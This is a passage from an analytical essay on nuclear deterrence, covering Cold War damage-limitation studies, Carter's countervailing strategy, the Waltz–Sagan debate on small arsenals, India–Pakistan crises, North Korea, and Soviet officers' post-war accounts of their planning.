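Shelters accounted for about half of the lives saved and cost $5.8 billion. Strikes on Soviet missile sites would add about 15 percentage points to what shelters alone could do, and would require $7.4 billion and roughly 1,000 Minuteman missiles beyond those the country wanted for other purposes. On these figures, shelters saved the most lives and needed no warheads, so a state with a minimum deterrent could have built them too.

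The analysts then asked what would happen if the Soviet Union responded. Keeping 70 per cent of American industry intact would cost 3.3 times what the Soviets spent on the missiles, or 4.3 times if they put one missile at each site instead of three. Missiles that the United States could not target made the biggest difference. When their number rose from 100 to 250, the cost of the same protection rose from $22 billion to $49 billion.

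The September study was more hopeful. It covered more kinds of defence, including the hunt for submarines, and estimated that 70 to 75 per cent of Americans would survive a Soviet second strike if each side spent the same amount. In a population of 210 million, that means 53 to 63 million deaths. The study concluded that the United States could keep a significant ability to limit damage at reasonable cost. It also found that missiles were useless against submarines at sea, and that aiming a second warhead at the same silo was often less cost-effective than other measures, which fits the table above.

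Their favourable figure assumed a Soviet second strike, launched after American missiles had already hit Soviet forces. The Joint Chiefs had told Kennedy in 1961 that nothing affected American losses more than whether the United States fired first or retaliated. Counterforce strikes limit damage most for the side that starts the war.

The September study also considered how the United States would respond if the Soviet Union tried to limit damage in the same way. For every $10 million the Soviets spent on missile defence, the Americans could restore the destruction they threatened by spending about $7 million on new submarine missiles. The Soviet Union could make the same calculation about American defences. In December 1963, McNamara had already rejected the 250 or 750 extra Minutemen the Air Force wanted because they would not "significantly improve the outcome of the war for us". By 1969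 a Pentagon analyst, Ivan Selin, was advising the deputy defence secretary that a major damage-limiting programme was "not feasible, in view of likely Soviet reactions".

The war plan changed less than the advice did. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) describes a June 1964 Joint Staff review in which the options still included attacks on nuclear forces, conventional forces and cities together.

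### The countervailing strategy

In 1969 the Nixon administration began looking for limited nuclear options, a search that Burr (2005) follows in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*. The search led to a 1974 order for smaller attack plans, but President Carter's advisers found that most of the new options were still massive. In July 1980 Carter signed a directive that officials called the countervailing strategy.

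Carter wrote in *Presidential Directive/NSC-59* (1980) that an enemy must see that it would not achieve its war aims and that it would suffer costs that were "unacceptable, or in any event greater than his gains". The cost requirement is the condition *p* × *D* > *G* with *p* taken as certain. The war-aims requirement lowers *G*, because an attacker that expects to be stopped has less to gain. A supporter of minimum deterrence accepts the cost requirement but considers the war-aims requirement unnecessary when the damage is large enough.

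Denying the enemy its aims required a much longer list of targets than punishment alone. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) lists nuclear forces, command centres, armies on the move and the industry that supplied them. Planners wanted to use satellites and other sensors to find targets and check whether strikes had destroyed them, so that they could strike again. They imagined a war lasting days or weeks, in which they would hold back some attacks on Soviet political control and general industry for later.

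Carter's advisers disagreed about what deterred Moscow. At a meeting in April 1979, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski thought it was the threat to the Soviet population. Defence Secretary Harold Brown disagreed, probably because he put more weight on military and leadership targets. Brzezinski still wanted limited options, since he thought all-out war was more likely if it was the only kind the United States could fight. The drafters believed that Soviet leaders had a concept of victory in nuclear war, which later research has cast doubt on.

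The strategy's missions conflicted. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked, "Who would be there to turn off the war if we nuked Soviet command ..." Threatening the rulers may frighten them more than threatening their cities, but a government that means to end a war by bargaining needs someone to bargain with. The strategy could delay attacks on political leaders, as its planners intended, but its first targets included the military command centres that relayed orders to stop fighting.

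The directive may have had less effect than the controversy suggests. Colonel William Odom, who helped draft it, later wrote that "little or nothing of consequence" was done about the change after Carter left office.

### Lives saved and threats believed

Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official, thought that the threat of punishment alone could fail to deter, even if the United States had plenty of weapons left. In his scenario, the Soviet Union destroys most American land-based missiles with a small part of its force. The president can still retaliate against Soviet cities but doesn't, because the Soviet Union would then use the rest of its force to destroy American cities. Soviet leaders foresee this and use the threat of such an attack to get their way in a crisis.

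McGeorge Bundy, Bernard Brodie, the physicist Richard Garwin and others replied that such an attack would probably fail, and that no Soviet leader could count on an American president not to retaliate. Their reply is convincing for an attack on the United States. If Soviet leaders stood to gain 10 units from an attack and lose cities worth 200 in retaliation, they would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that the president would not retaliate. In 1983 a commission appointed by President Reagan came close to this view when it judged that the United States could tolerate vulnerable silos because its other forces were not vulnerable. The reply is weaker for an attack on an ally, because the gain can be larger and the president has more reason to hesitate.

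Damage limitation would fix that weakness only if it reduced American losses to a level a president might accept. In the silo example, two warheads per silo leave 12 missiles. If each carries one warhead, 80 per cent work and 90 per cent of those get through, about nine arrive, close to the ten cities that Glenn Snyder guessed would deter Moscow. At ten warheads per missile, about 86 arrive. Cutting the number that arrive from 200 to nine would save tens of millions of lives. But a president who would not start a nuclear war if it meant losing 200 cities would probably not start one if it meant losing nine. If one city is enough to deter Americans, as Boyd argued, the reduction does nothing to protect allies. Damage limitation is therefore easier to justify as a way to save lives than as a way to make threats believable.

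Trying to limit damage may also make war more likely. Missiles aimed at silos are wasted if the silos are empty when they arrive, so a government that relies on them has a reason to fire early. Its opponent has a reason to fire on warning, before it loses its weapons. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum to General Taylor at the height of the Berlin crisis, outlined the White House aide Carl Kaysen's alternative to the SIOP, a small surprise attack on Soviet intercontinental forces. Because it was small, the attack would have killed far fewer people than the SIOP, but it depended on surprise. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, worried in 1980 that the new emphasis on targeting command centres could "only increase Soviet perceptions of vulnerability". The United States also felt pressure to fire early. Carter's directive included a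 planned option to launch on warning, which some of his own staff called "operationally a very dangerous thing".

Defenders of damage limitation can answer that both sides already had weapons that threatened the other's nuclear forces, and that if one side gave them up, the other would still have them. That is a reason to protect one's own forces, since vulnerable forces invite attack, but a poor reason to threaten the other side's.

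### Does superiority pay?

Even if a superior force cannot make nuclear war tolerable, it may help a government win crises. The best-known test is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Henry Kissinger later estimated that the United States had about 2,000 strategic weapons and the Soviet Union had 60 or 70. The United States put its bombers and missiles on their highest alert of the Cold War, and the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba.

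To settle the Cuban missile crisis, the United States also agreed to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, which makes the outcome look less like a victory for nuclear superiority. Burr thinks that the danger of war pushed both leaders towards a settlement, and that reaching one would have been far harder without concessions on both sides. The Joint Chiefs had told Kennedy a year earlier to expect Soviet weapons to get through whatever he did. Kennedy also had advantages besides nuclear superiority, including stronger conventional forces around Cuba.

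Political scientists have compared many cases to avoid relying on any single one. Kroenig concludes that nuclear superiority makes a state more willing to run risks, while Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that it does little to help states coerce others. Both could be right. A superior state might do well when it resists a challenge and badly when it demands that another state give something up, because the state defending what it already holds usually cares more.

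Statistics cannot easily settle whether nuclear superiority helps in a crisis, because there have been few crises between nuclear powers and it is hard to say who won some of them. If the superior side had won 12 of 20 crises, its success rate would be 60 per cent, but recording Cuba and one other victory as draws would cut it to 50. Leaders also choose which crises to enter. A weaker state stays out of those it expects to lose, so the record contains mostly crises in which it cared a great deal about the outcome, and this makes superiority look less useful than it is. But superior states have often also been richer and had stronger conventional forces, which makes their warheads look more useful than they are.

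### Two large rivals after New START

For decades, the United States planned its forces around one large opponent. It now faces Russia, with about 1,796 deployed warheads, and China, which had only 34 in January 2026 but is filling its new silo fields with missiles. New START expired in February 2026, so no treaty now limits how many long-range warheads the United States and Russia deploy.

Americans disagree about whether the United States needs a larger arsenal to face two rivals. Payne argues for a wide margin above any supposed minimum, which suggests a larger one, while Defense Priorities sees no value even in the present American lead over China.

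How many warheads are enough depends largely on the mission. To deliver 100 warheads on each rival after absorbing a first strike, at the earlier delivery rate of 36 per cent, the United States would need 278 warheads for one rival and 556 for both, since it might have to retaliate against both at once. If China doubles its silos, the requirement stays at 556 unless the new missiles also endanger more American weapons.

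If it also wants to destroy the silos of both rivals, and each has 300, it needs another 1,200 warheads at two per silo, for a total of 1,756. That leaves only 14 of its 1,770 deployed warheads for other military targets, for allies or for a reserve. If both rivals double their silos, the total rises to 2,956. The present force is too small for the longer list of missions, but several times larger than punishment alone requires.

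The United States could add warheads quickly because it has about 1,930 that are not deployed. Russia has about 2,600, but roughly 1,800 of those are shorter-range weapons, so an American advocate of expansion might see an advantage. Loading more warheads onto missiles in silos would make each silo a more valuable target, the problem that began the argument for submarines in the 1950s. Putting the warheads on submarines would avoid that problem. But submarine warheads are now accurate enough to threaten silos, so Russia and China would have to consider whether the additions were for retaliation or for a first strike. China has so far responded by building more silos.

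## Do small survivable arsenals stabilize new nuclear rivalries?

The United States and the Soviet Union were far apart, and they had money and decades in which to learn how to protect their nuclear forces. India and Pakistan share a border and a territorial dispute, and North Korea is poor. If the argument for minimum deterrence applies everywhere, a few well-hidden warheads should protect these states from attack too.

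The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that small survivable arsenals would stabilize new nuclear rivalries. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, disagreed, and the two published their dispute in a 1995 book, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*.

### A few hidden bombs

Waltz's argument runs as follows:

1. A few warheads can destroy enough cities to outweigh anything an attacker could gain.
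2. Even a poor state can hide a few warheads and deliver them.
3. An attacker that isn't sure of destroying them all has to expect that it might lose cities.
4. Rulers of every kind avoid such risks, because they want a country to rule.
5. Therefore rivals with small nuclear forces are very unlikely to fight a major war.

Waltz called American estimates of unacceptable damage "absurdly high". More than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities, and more than a quarter of Syria's in three. Even the Soviet Union had a quarter of its urban population and a quarter of its industry in its ten largest cities. Waltz asked whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons if two of them might survive to fall on Tripoli and Benghazi.

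Waltz suggested that a small state could protect its weapons by deploying ten real ones and ten dummies, and letting others suppose it had more. It could also send bombs across a border by truck. An attacker would have to know how many weapons there were, where each one was, and that nobody would move or fire them first. Waltz's example of this first-strike uncertainty was Cuba in 1962, when the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not guarantee the rest.

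Waltz's fourth premise does not require rulers to make fine calculations. Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator, stopped goading Britain as soon as it looked as if British troops might come. Waltz also replied to Wohlstetter's worry that a desperate Soviet leadership might strike first because waiting looked worse. He asked how a regime could save itself by attacking an opponent that could retaliate, and he expected other states to take care not to corner a nuclear power. But he conceded that a government might strike first if it believed it was about to be attacked, which is the case most damaging to small forces.

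The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the joint book, doubts that fear of losing a few cities is as decisive as Waltz thought. Waltz believed the United States was deterred from attacking Cuba because 10 per cent of the missiles there might survive. The reviewer thinks the United States would probably have invaded at the end of October 1962 without a settlement, even though it believed some of the missiles would be ready to fire by then. The reviewer also notes that Soviet foreign policy hardened after the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, when Waltz's theory would predict more caution. Neither example ended in war, so they show that nuclear-armed leaders take risks but not how far they would go.

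### Generals and preventive war

In *More Will Be Worse*, his chapter of the joint book, Sagan agrees that a sensible state would want a small, safe, survivable force. He doubts it would get one, because the military organizations that run the weapons follow routines, protect their budgets and tend to learn only after something has gone wrong. Most of his evidence is American, but he reasons that if a professional military under firm civilian control had these problems, other militaries would have them worse.

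The most dangerous time for a small force is while it is being built. Waltz thought rivals would rarely attack even then. A strike on a state without a bomb would only delay its weapons program unless the attacker kept striking or occupied the country, and he thought Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor had made Arab states more determined and more secretive. Once the state might have even a crude bomb, attacking it would be too risky.

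Sagan replies that officers are readier than civilians to fight now rather than later, because they tend to see war as inevitable and leave its political aftermath to others. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining warned the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the United States would soon entrust its survival to "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". In November 1954, five years after the first Soviet test, Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee a good outcome in a nuclear war only if it came before "Soviet achievement of atomic plenty".

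Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both rejected preventive war. Truman's reasons were mostly moral and domestic. Eisenhower doubted that war was inevitable and asked a group of officers what they would do with a ruined, starving territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. Because they had these other reasons, their refusals are poor evidence that a small Soviet arsenal frightened American leaders into caution.

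China's early years as a nuclear power don't settle the question either. In the early 1960s, the US Joint Chiefs wanted to consider using nuclear weapons to attack China's nuclear sites, and in 1969 Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock Chinese sites. Civilian leaders stopped both plans, partly because they worried about how the other superpower would react. China had no nuclear weapons in the first case and very few in the second, so the other superpower's larger arsenal may have protected it more than its own did.

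Waltz thought soldiers might be more cautious than civilians, because they dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like. Sagan's own evidence partly supports this. Truman's military and civilian advisers alike opposed using the bomb in Korea in late 1950, and the civilians who called for preventive war included the philosopher Bertrand Russell. But Sagan's documents also show that senior officers kept proposing preventive war after their opponent had nuclear weapons, and that civilians overruled them. This supports his claim, which is narrower than a general charge of recklessness.

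Sagan was most worried about countries where civilians might not be able to restrain the military. He pointed to Pakistan, where the army had governed for more than half of the country's history. In 1965 Pakistan went to war over Kashmir to get ahead of an expected Indian military build-up. But India had no nuclear weapons then, so the episode is weak evidence of how Pakistani generals would treat an opponent that could retaliate.

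### Why a force may not be survivable

Waltz wrote that nuclear forces are seldom delicate "because no state wants delicate forces". Sagan answers that a military may have other priorities. Concrete shelters use money that could buy missiles, and officers who expect to fire first see little point in building shelters.

In the mid-1950s Strategic Air Command planned to send its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases that the Soviet Union could easily attack. Air Force rules also required each base's facilities to be close together to save money on pipes and roads. RAND's analysts found the problem, but Strategic Air Command resisted changing its plans until the analysts briefed senior Air Force leaders.

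Polaris, the missile on which Admiral Burke based his case for finite deterrence, had a similar start. In the early 1950s senior admirals feared that it would take money from their ships, and submariners thought submarines were for sinking ships. Its supporters in the Navy had to get the backing of a committee of civilian outsiders, and the Navy became enthusiastic after civilians had pushed it into the programme.

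Routines can also give away a hidden force. The Soviet military surrounded its secret missile silos with three fences and built access roads with unusually wide curves, so American photo analysts learned to spot them. In the early 1970s the Soviet Navy sent unencrypted messages to its Pacific missile submarine base through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk, and put up a sign telling fishermen not to anchor there. An American submarine found the cable and tapped it, and the US Navy learned when and where the Soviet submarines would patrol. It had an attack submarine follow each one.

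In 1967 Egypt had more than twice as many bombers and fighters as Israel, and President Nasser said Israel's fear of them would prevent a war. During the crisis Egypt's air force parked most of its planes wing tip to wing tip, as the Americans had at Clark Field. Its dawn patrols ended every day at 7:30. Israel attacked at 7:45, while the planes were refuelling and the pilots were at breakfast, and destroyed nearly the whole force.

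If all the crews in a small force share a habit, an adversary that discovers it can find most of the force at once, and the state that owns the force might not know that anything had changed.

Waltz blamed the superpowers' oversized arsenals on "decades of fuzzy thinking". Sagan replied that if muddled thinking could lead a government to build far too many weapons, it could also lead one to protect too few, and this argument is hard to answer. His cases do not show that small forces will fail, because survivability depends on what the attacker knows. Nobody attacked the Soviet submarines, and China's opponents overrated its weak force for years. But the cases do show that hiding a force takes much more time, skill and outside pressure than Waltz's examples of a truck and dummy weapons suggest.

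### Accidents

Waltz thought new nuclear states would look after their weapons because they had strong reasons to. Older nuclear states had done so when their forces were crude and relations among them were at their worst.

Sagan relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave operators little time to react. During the Cuban missile crisis, Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific on a schedule set before the crisis, and nobody considered how the Soviet Union might interpret it. On 28 October, American air defence officers were wrongly told that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had inserted a training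 tape.

Extra safeguards can create new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber circling above the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, to find out whether a loss of contact with the radar meant an attack or just a broken link. The bomber carried thermonuclear weapons. If it had crashed and one had exploded, the explosion would have looked to the Air Force like proof of a Soviet attack.

New nuclear states have less money for safety devices and, if their rivals are neighbours, much less time to check a warning. Leaders who fear dying in the opening attack may also give officers advance permission to fire. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein told commanders to fire biological and chemical weapons at Israel if they believed Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. On 28 January 1991, American bombers hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet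 and Israeli governments asked Washington about it. An Iraqi missile officer who had lost contact with Baghdad might have mistaken it for a nuclear attack.

Sagan thinks the superpowers should learn from some of the newer nuclear states, which kept very few weapons, stored the components apart from the missiles and put civilians in charge of the warheads. Minimum deterrence makes this easier, because a government that only wants to punish an attack can take days to retaliate. But stored warheads depend on warning of an attack, as China's did. India and Pakistan still keep nearly all of their warheads in storage, so the absence of nuclear accidents in South Asia is weak evidence about what would happen if both sides kept warheads on their missiles.

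### Kargil and the fighting since

India and Pakistan are the best test case in this debate because they had fought three wars before both openly acquired nuclear weapons. Sagan's *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* reports that India tested five devices in May 1998 and that Pakistan claimed six tests soon after, five to match India's and one to answer an Indian test in 1974. Waltz later wrote in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* that the tests had brought "a prolonged peace".

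In 1999 India discovered that Pakistan had secretly moved a sizable force into remote mountain outposts near Kargil, on the Indian side of Kashmir. *Conditional restraint*, an article on the war, describes how Indian soldiers fought for weeks to retake the outposts, sometimes hand to hand after climbing cliffs, while the air force bombed the Pakistani positions. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, this was the first military clash between two nuclear-armed powers since Soviet and Chinese troops fought in 1969.

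The 1999 Kargil war stayed limited, and scholars disagree about why. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, thinks nuclear caution is the best explanation. *Conditional restraint* argues that Kargil is not a case of nuclear deterrence. *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments* emphasizes outside powers, which pressed India and Pakistan to back down in 1999, in the military standoff of 2001–02 and after the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Nuclear caution and outside pressure are compatible explanations, since outsiders intervened partly because they feared a nuclear war. But if peace depends on a mediator, small arsenals are not enough by themselves to stabilize the rivalry.

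Waltz's first account of deterrence fits Kargil better than his later one. In 1981 he wrote, "Where territorial claims are shadowy and disputed, deterrent writs do not run," and Kashmir is such a territory. His later claim that countries with nuclear weapons do not fight wars against one another is true only if Kargil was too small to count as a war.

Nuclear weapons discourage a major war, but rivals who feel safe from one may be more willing to fight small ones. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. Suppose Pakistani leaders value capturing mountain outposts at 5 units and their own cities at 200. The threat of Indian nuclear retaliation would deter them from a raid only if they thought the chance of it was above 2.5 per cent. They might put that chance at 90 per cent if they used nuclear weapons themselves, but near zero if they only raided the outposts. The same Indian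 force would then deter a nuclear attack but not the raid.

India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, and again stopped short of all-out war. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) credits leaders on both sides with containing their crises rather skilfully after the initial violence. It adds that they are no less willing to take risks than before, since India now wants to show that it can and will hurt Pakistan in response to terrorist attacks. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, also expects nuclear weapons to prevent all-out war but not further terrorism and retaliation. He thinks deterrence between the two is unstable because they give their weapons different roles.

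### Does assured retaliation deter conventional attack?

India's doctrine is not to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan, the weaker side in a conventional war, sees its weapons as a last resort for reversing a defeat that threatens its existence. This difference bears on the political scientist Vipin Narang's question of whether assured retaliation by regional nuclear powers deters conventional attack or only nuclear attack.

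Kargil suggests that minimum deterrence prevents only nuclear attack. India's promise to retaliate after a nuclear strike gave Pakistan little reason to fear sending soldiers into the mountains. Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons first may have deterred more, since India has struck back after terrorist attacks but has not tried to conquer Pakistan. Carnegie points out, though, that India is larger and richer and has its own reasons to keep any conflict non-nuclear, so it might have held back from a full invasion anyway.

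It is hard to compare such postures statistically, because there are few regional nuclear powers and each chose its posture in response to the threats it faced. A state that threatens to fire first may do so because it expects to be invaded, and it may then suffer more attacks than a safer state even if its threat has prevented several. Attacks are also few enough that a drop in their number may be due to chance. Suppose a state that averages four attacks in a period suffers two after changing its posture. If attacks came at random, it would have suffered two or fewer about 24 per cent of the time without the change.

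Threatening to use nuclear weapons first also carries risks that a minimum deterrent avoids. To stop an invasion, the weapons have to be ready early in a war, possibly near the front, where accidents and unauthorized launches are most likely. In the 1950s, Burke proposed leaving conventional attacks to conventional forces, and India's doctrine implies the same approach. Pakistan would struggle to do this because India's army is much larger than its own.

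### What a quiet record can show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in South Asia, which Waltz's supporters can reasonably count in his favour. But Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) points out that his theory has to hold in every crisis, so a single disaster would vindicate Sagan.

If the chance of nuclear war between India and Pakistan had been 1 per cent a year since 1998, the chance of avoiding one for 28 years would have been 75 per cent. At 5 per cent a year it would have been 24 per cent, and at 10 per cent a year only 5 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore good evidence against a very high annual risk. But it is weak evidence for telling a risk of 1 per cent a year from almost none, and 1 per cent a year adds up to about 40 per cent over 50 years.

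### North Korea

North Korea is weaker evidence for Waltz's position than it first appears. *Waltz Responds*, his reply to Sagan, notes that President George W. Bush called a nuclear North Korea "unacceptable" and that the United States then quietly accepted one. But it also says that attacking the nuclear facilities would have been unacceptable. If that was true while North Korea was still building its first weapons, something other than those weapons was already protecting it.

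The programme also illustrates Sagan's point about routines. In the early 1990s North Korea tried to hide nuclear waste at its Yongbyon reactor site. Soviet specialists had trained its technicians, who copied the Soviet layout for waste storage so closely that American intelligence agencies recognized the pattern of round and square holes. Mobile missiles may be easier to hide than buildings, but the case suggests that secrecy can be difficult even for a very closed state.

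North Korea has about 60 warheads, several times the ten that Waltz thought a small state might need. Its leaders may have expanded the arsenal because they doubt that ten would survive an attack and get past American missile defences, or because they want to do more than deter an attack on their country.

North Korea has threatened to launch automatically if an attack endangers its command system. Waltz held that a sound deterrent must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm. A government confident that its leaders, communications and some of its missiles would survive an attack would not need such a rule. North Korea's leaders may be bluffing to make retaliation look more certain. If they mean it, they have repeated Saddam Hussein's solution with nuclear weapons, and a large conventional explosion or a failed communications link during a war could set off a launch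 that nobody in Pyongyang had ordered.

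## Why rivals disagreed about how much was enough

Governments and theorists such as Waltz reach different answers about how much is enough, partly because they put different values on the terms of *p* × *D* > *G*. Rivals can disagree about the chance that retaliation will arrive, how much harm would be unbearable, and what an attack would win. Arms factories, armed services and budgets also affect the answer, whatever the enemy thinks.

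The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed on all these points for decades. After the Cold War, American researchers interviewed Soviet officers and weapons designers and compared their answers with what Washington had believed.

### Team B and the Soviet generals

In 1976 the Director of Central Intelligence asked outside experts to write an alternative to the official estimate of Soviet strategic aims, because critics thought such estimates were too generous to Moscow. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the group, which became known as Team B. Hines (1995) notes in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* that its members had a reputation for taking "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders believed that "nuclear war could be fought and won". Pipes made the same case publicly in his Commentary article *Why the Soviet Union Thinks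 It Could Fight & Win a Nuclear War*.

If Pipes was right, a threat to ruin Soviet cities might not deter, because Soviet leaders expected their country to recover and come out ahead. U.S. officials disagreed about this. The intelligence branches of the armed services thought Soviet leaders believed they could survive a war and dominate the world after it. The State Department's intelligence bureau refused to describe Soviet aims in those terms. Harold Brown, who became Secretary of Defense in 1977, did not think Soviet civilian leaders expected to win.

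John Hines, a former army officer and Washington defence analyst, interviewed about twenty former Soviet officers, designers and officials in the early 1990s. He used the interviews in both his thesis and a report for the Pentagon, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), so the two works amount to one body of evidence.

The interviews support Team B's view that the Soviet Union sought nuclear superiority. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the Soviet General Staff on doctrine, acknowledged that his country had tried to gain it, "just as the U.S." did. Vitalii Tsygichko, who modelled nuclear war for Soviet military intelligence, said that Moscow officially accepted parity only after 1985. But the interviewees did not connect superiority with victory. They thought the nuclear balance was unstable, so a side that was not moving ahead would soon fall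 behind.

In 1968 a missile research institute told the Soviet defence minister, Andrei Grechko, that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. By 1981 the General Staff had concluded that using nuclear weapons in Europe would be catastrophic and would hinder its own operations.

Retired officers of a defeated state had reasons to present themselves as peaceable, and they were recalling events from up to thirty years before. Hines could not get into the relevant archives to check their accounts. But the officers also admitted things that did them no credit, such as the drive for superiority and plans to strike pre-emptively. Pavel Podvig, a Russian arms control researcher, reached a similar conclusion from documents on the Soviet missile programme in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). He found that the United States had seriously overestimated Soviet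 land-based missiles, and that Moscow had neither a plan nor the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Together, the officers' accounts and the documents make a strong case against Team B's main claim, though they are weaker evidence of how Soviet leaders would have acted in a desperate crisis.

### How likely was retaliation?

Each superpower worried more about its ability to retaliate than its rival thought necessary. In the 1960s, Soviet crews needed five or six hours to fuel their missiles and two or three more to fit the warheads. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who headed a scientific committee of the Soviet missile forces, later calculated that the country could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The missile forces' institute put the figure at 10 per cent.

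The Soviet Union had more than 1,400 land-based missiles in the late 1970s. If these rates applied then, it could have launched between about 30 and 150 of them. Many of its land-based missiles carried several warheads, and it also had missiles on submarines. An advocate of minimum deterrence might have called this enough, but Soviet planners saw a force that would lose at least nine-tenths of its strength because its command system was fragile.

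Soviet planners also misjudged American missile silos. Between 1964 and 1966, the General Staff set off conventional charges near test silos at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, to imitate nuclear explosions at ground level. The shock often jammed the silo doors, and in some soils a blast a kilometre away could push a whole silo three metres out of the ground. In Tsygichko's models, an explosion in the air was only 15 to 25 per cent as effective as one at ground level.

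The Soviet military wrongly assumed that the Americans shared its view of how vulnerable missile silos were. American planners preferred air bursts because they wanted destruction that satellites could confirm, such as wrecked silo doors. When satellite photographs showed American silos with fairly thin covers, close to one another and to their control centres, the General Staff inferred that the United States did not expect its missiles to survive an attack and therefore meant to fire them first.

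Many American analysts made the opposite mistake, thinking the Soviet Union had cut its missiles' launch times to within a minute so that it could strike first. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who was responsible for the missile forces' control systems, told Hines and colleagues that the purpose was to launch before American warheads arrived. Soviet radar could confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide, the order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites and the missiles took a minute to get ready, less than three minutes would remain. Fast launch times also suit a surprise attack, so analysts could not infer the purpose from the missiles alone.

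### What would have been unbearable?

Korobushin also said that Soviet planners considered unacceptable damage to be the destruction of 40 to 45 per cent of American gross domestic product, and that they believed the Americans had set the figure for the Soviet Union at 30 to 40 per cent.

| | Damage to the United States | Damage to the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet standard, according to Korobushin | 40–45% of GDP | |
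| American standard, as Korobushin understood it | | 30–40% of GDP |
| American standard under McNamara | | Half of industry and 20–25% of the population |

Industry and GDP are different measures, but Korobushin seems to have thought the American standard was lower than it was. His figures leave out deaths, which drove McNamara's requirement for warheads. They are also one officer's recollection, and he added that planners had sized the Soviet force for launching under attack, not around an idea of deterrence. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of why the Soviet Union built so many missiles.

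Soviet leaders' private reactions are better evidence that they feared nuclear war. In a 1972 exercise, officers told Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that a simulated American first strike had killed 80 million people and destroyed 85 per cent of industry. The deaths, about a third of the population, were well above McNamara's standard. The officers then asked him to press a button to launch a practice retaliation. Danilevich, who was there, said that Brezhnev turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked Grechko several times whether it was definitely an exercise. According to Danilevich, the political leaders did not take part in another nuclear exercise through 1990.

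The military did not circulate the exercise's results. Later models assumed that more American warheads would fail or miss, which reduced the estimated damage. Danilevich said that officials suppressed or altered such studies to protect morale, and Tsygichko said that ideology required an official belief that the Soviet Union could win. American analysts could therefore see the confident doctrine but not the gloomy calculations.

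They also saw bunkers for Soviet leaders and stores of food, which suggested preparations to survive a nuclear war. Hines thinks the Soviets made these preparations because they doubted they could prevent an attack and because Politburo members hoped to save themselves. The interviewees did not entirely agree. Tsygichko thought the enormous spending showed that the leaders were prepared to enter a nuclear war in some circumstances.

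Payne cites Brown's view in 1980 that American forces should threaten "what the Soviets consider most important to them", including their armed forces and their means of political control. The interviews suggest that Soviet leaders were also terrified of losing their cities, but do not show that Brown was wrong about what they valued most. Payne argues that a government should learn how an opponent makes decisions before asking how many weapons will deter them. This is sensible advice, but Washington still had to guess how Soviet leaders would decide, even after decades of studying them.

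### What could an attack win?

Pipes and his colleagues worried about a Soviet leadership that expected to win a nuclear war. Soviet officers worried more about being attacked first. Nearly all of Hines's interviewees said they had thought the United States was preparing a first strike, even though Washington had repeatedly said its strategy was deterrence. They pointed to accurate American warheads, Washington's refusal to rule out using nuclear weapons first, and the Pershing II missiles that reached Europe in the 1980s and could hit Soviet command centres with little warning.

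The German surprise attack of June 1941 shaped the Soviet view. Grechko reportedly said that a country that planned only to retaliate would repeat the mistake of 1941 by waiting to be struck on the head. Fear of another surprise attack raised *G* for Soviet leaders. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's defence department, recalled that his office considered the early 1980s a pre-war period and organized night shifts so that someone was always on duty.

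James Schlesinger, an American defence secretary in the 1970s, believed that Soviet leaders did not expect the United States to attack without provocation. If he underestimated their fear of attack, he also underestimated what they might hope to gain by striking first in a crisis. Burr and Savranskaya point out in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) that an American president who thought a Soviet pre-emptive strike unlikely might have taken a step in a crisis that provoked one.

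The Soviet fear had some basis. The American war plan of the 1960s included an option to strike first if the United States had unequivocal warning that an attack was coming. Soviet officers wanted the same option, and Hines thinks they never fully gave it up, even after their political leaders renounced it in about 1980. Each side planned to strike first if it became sure the other was about to, so a false alarm in either capital could have started a war.

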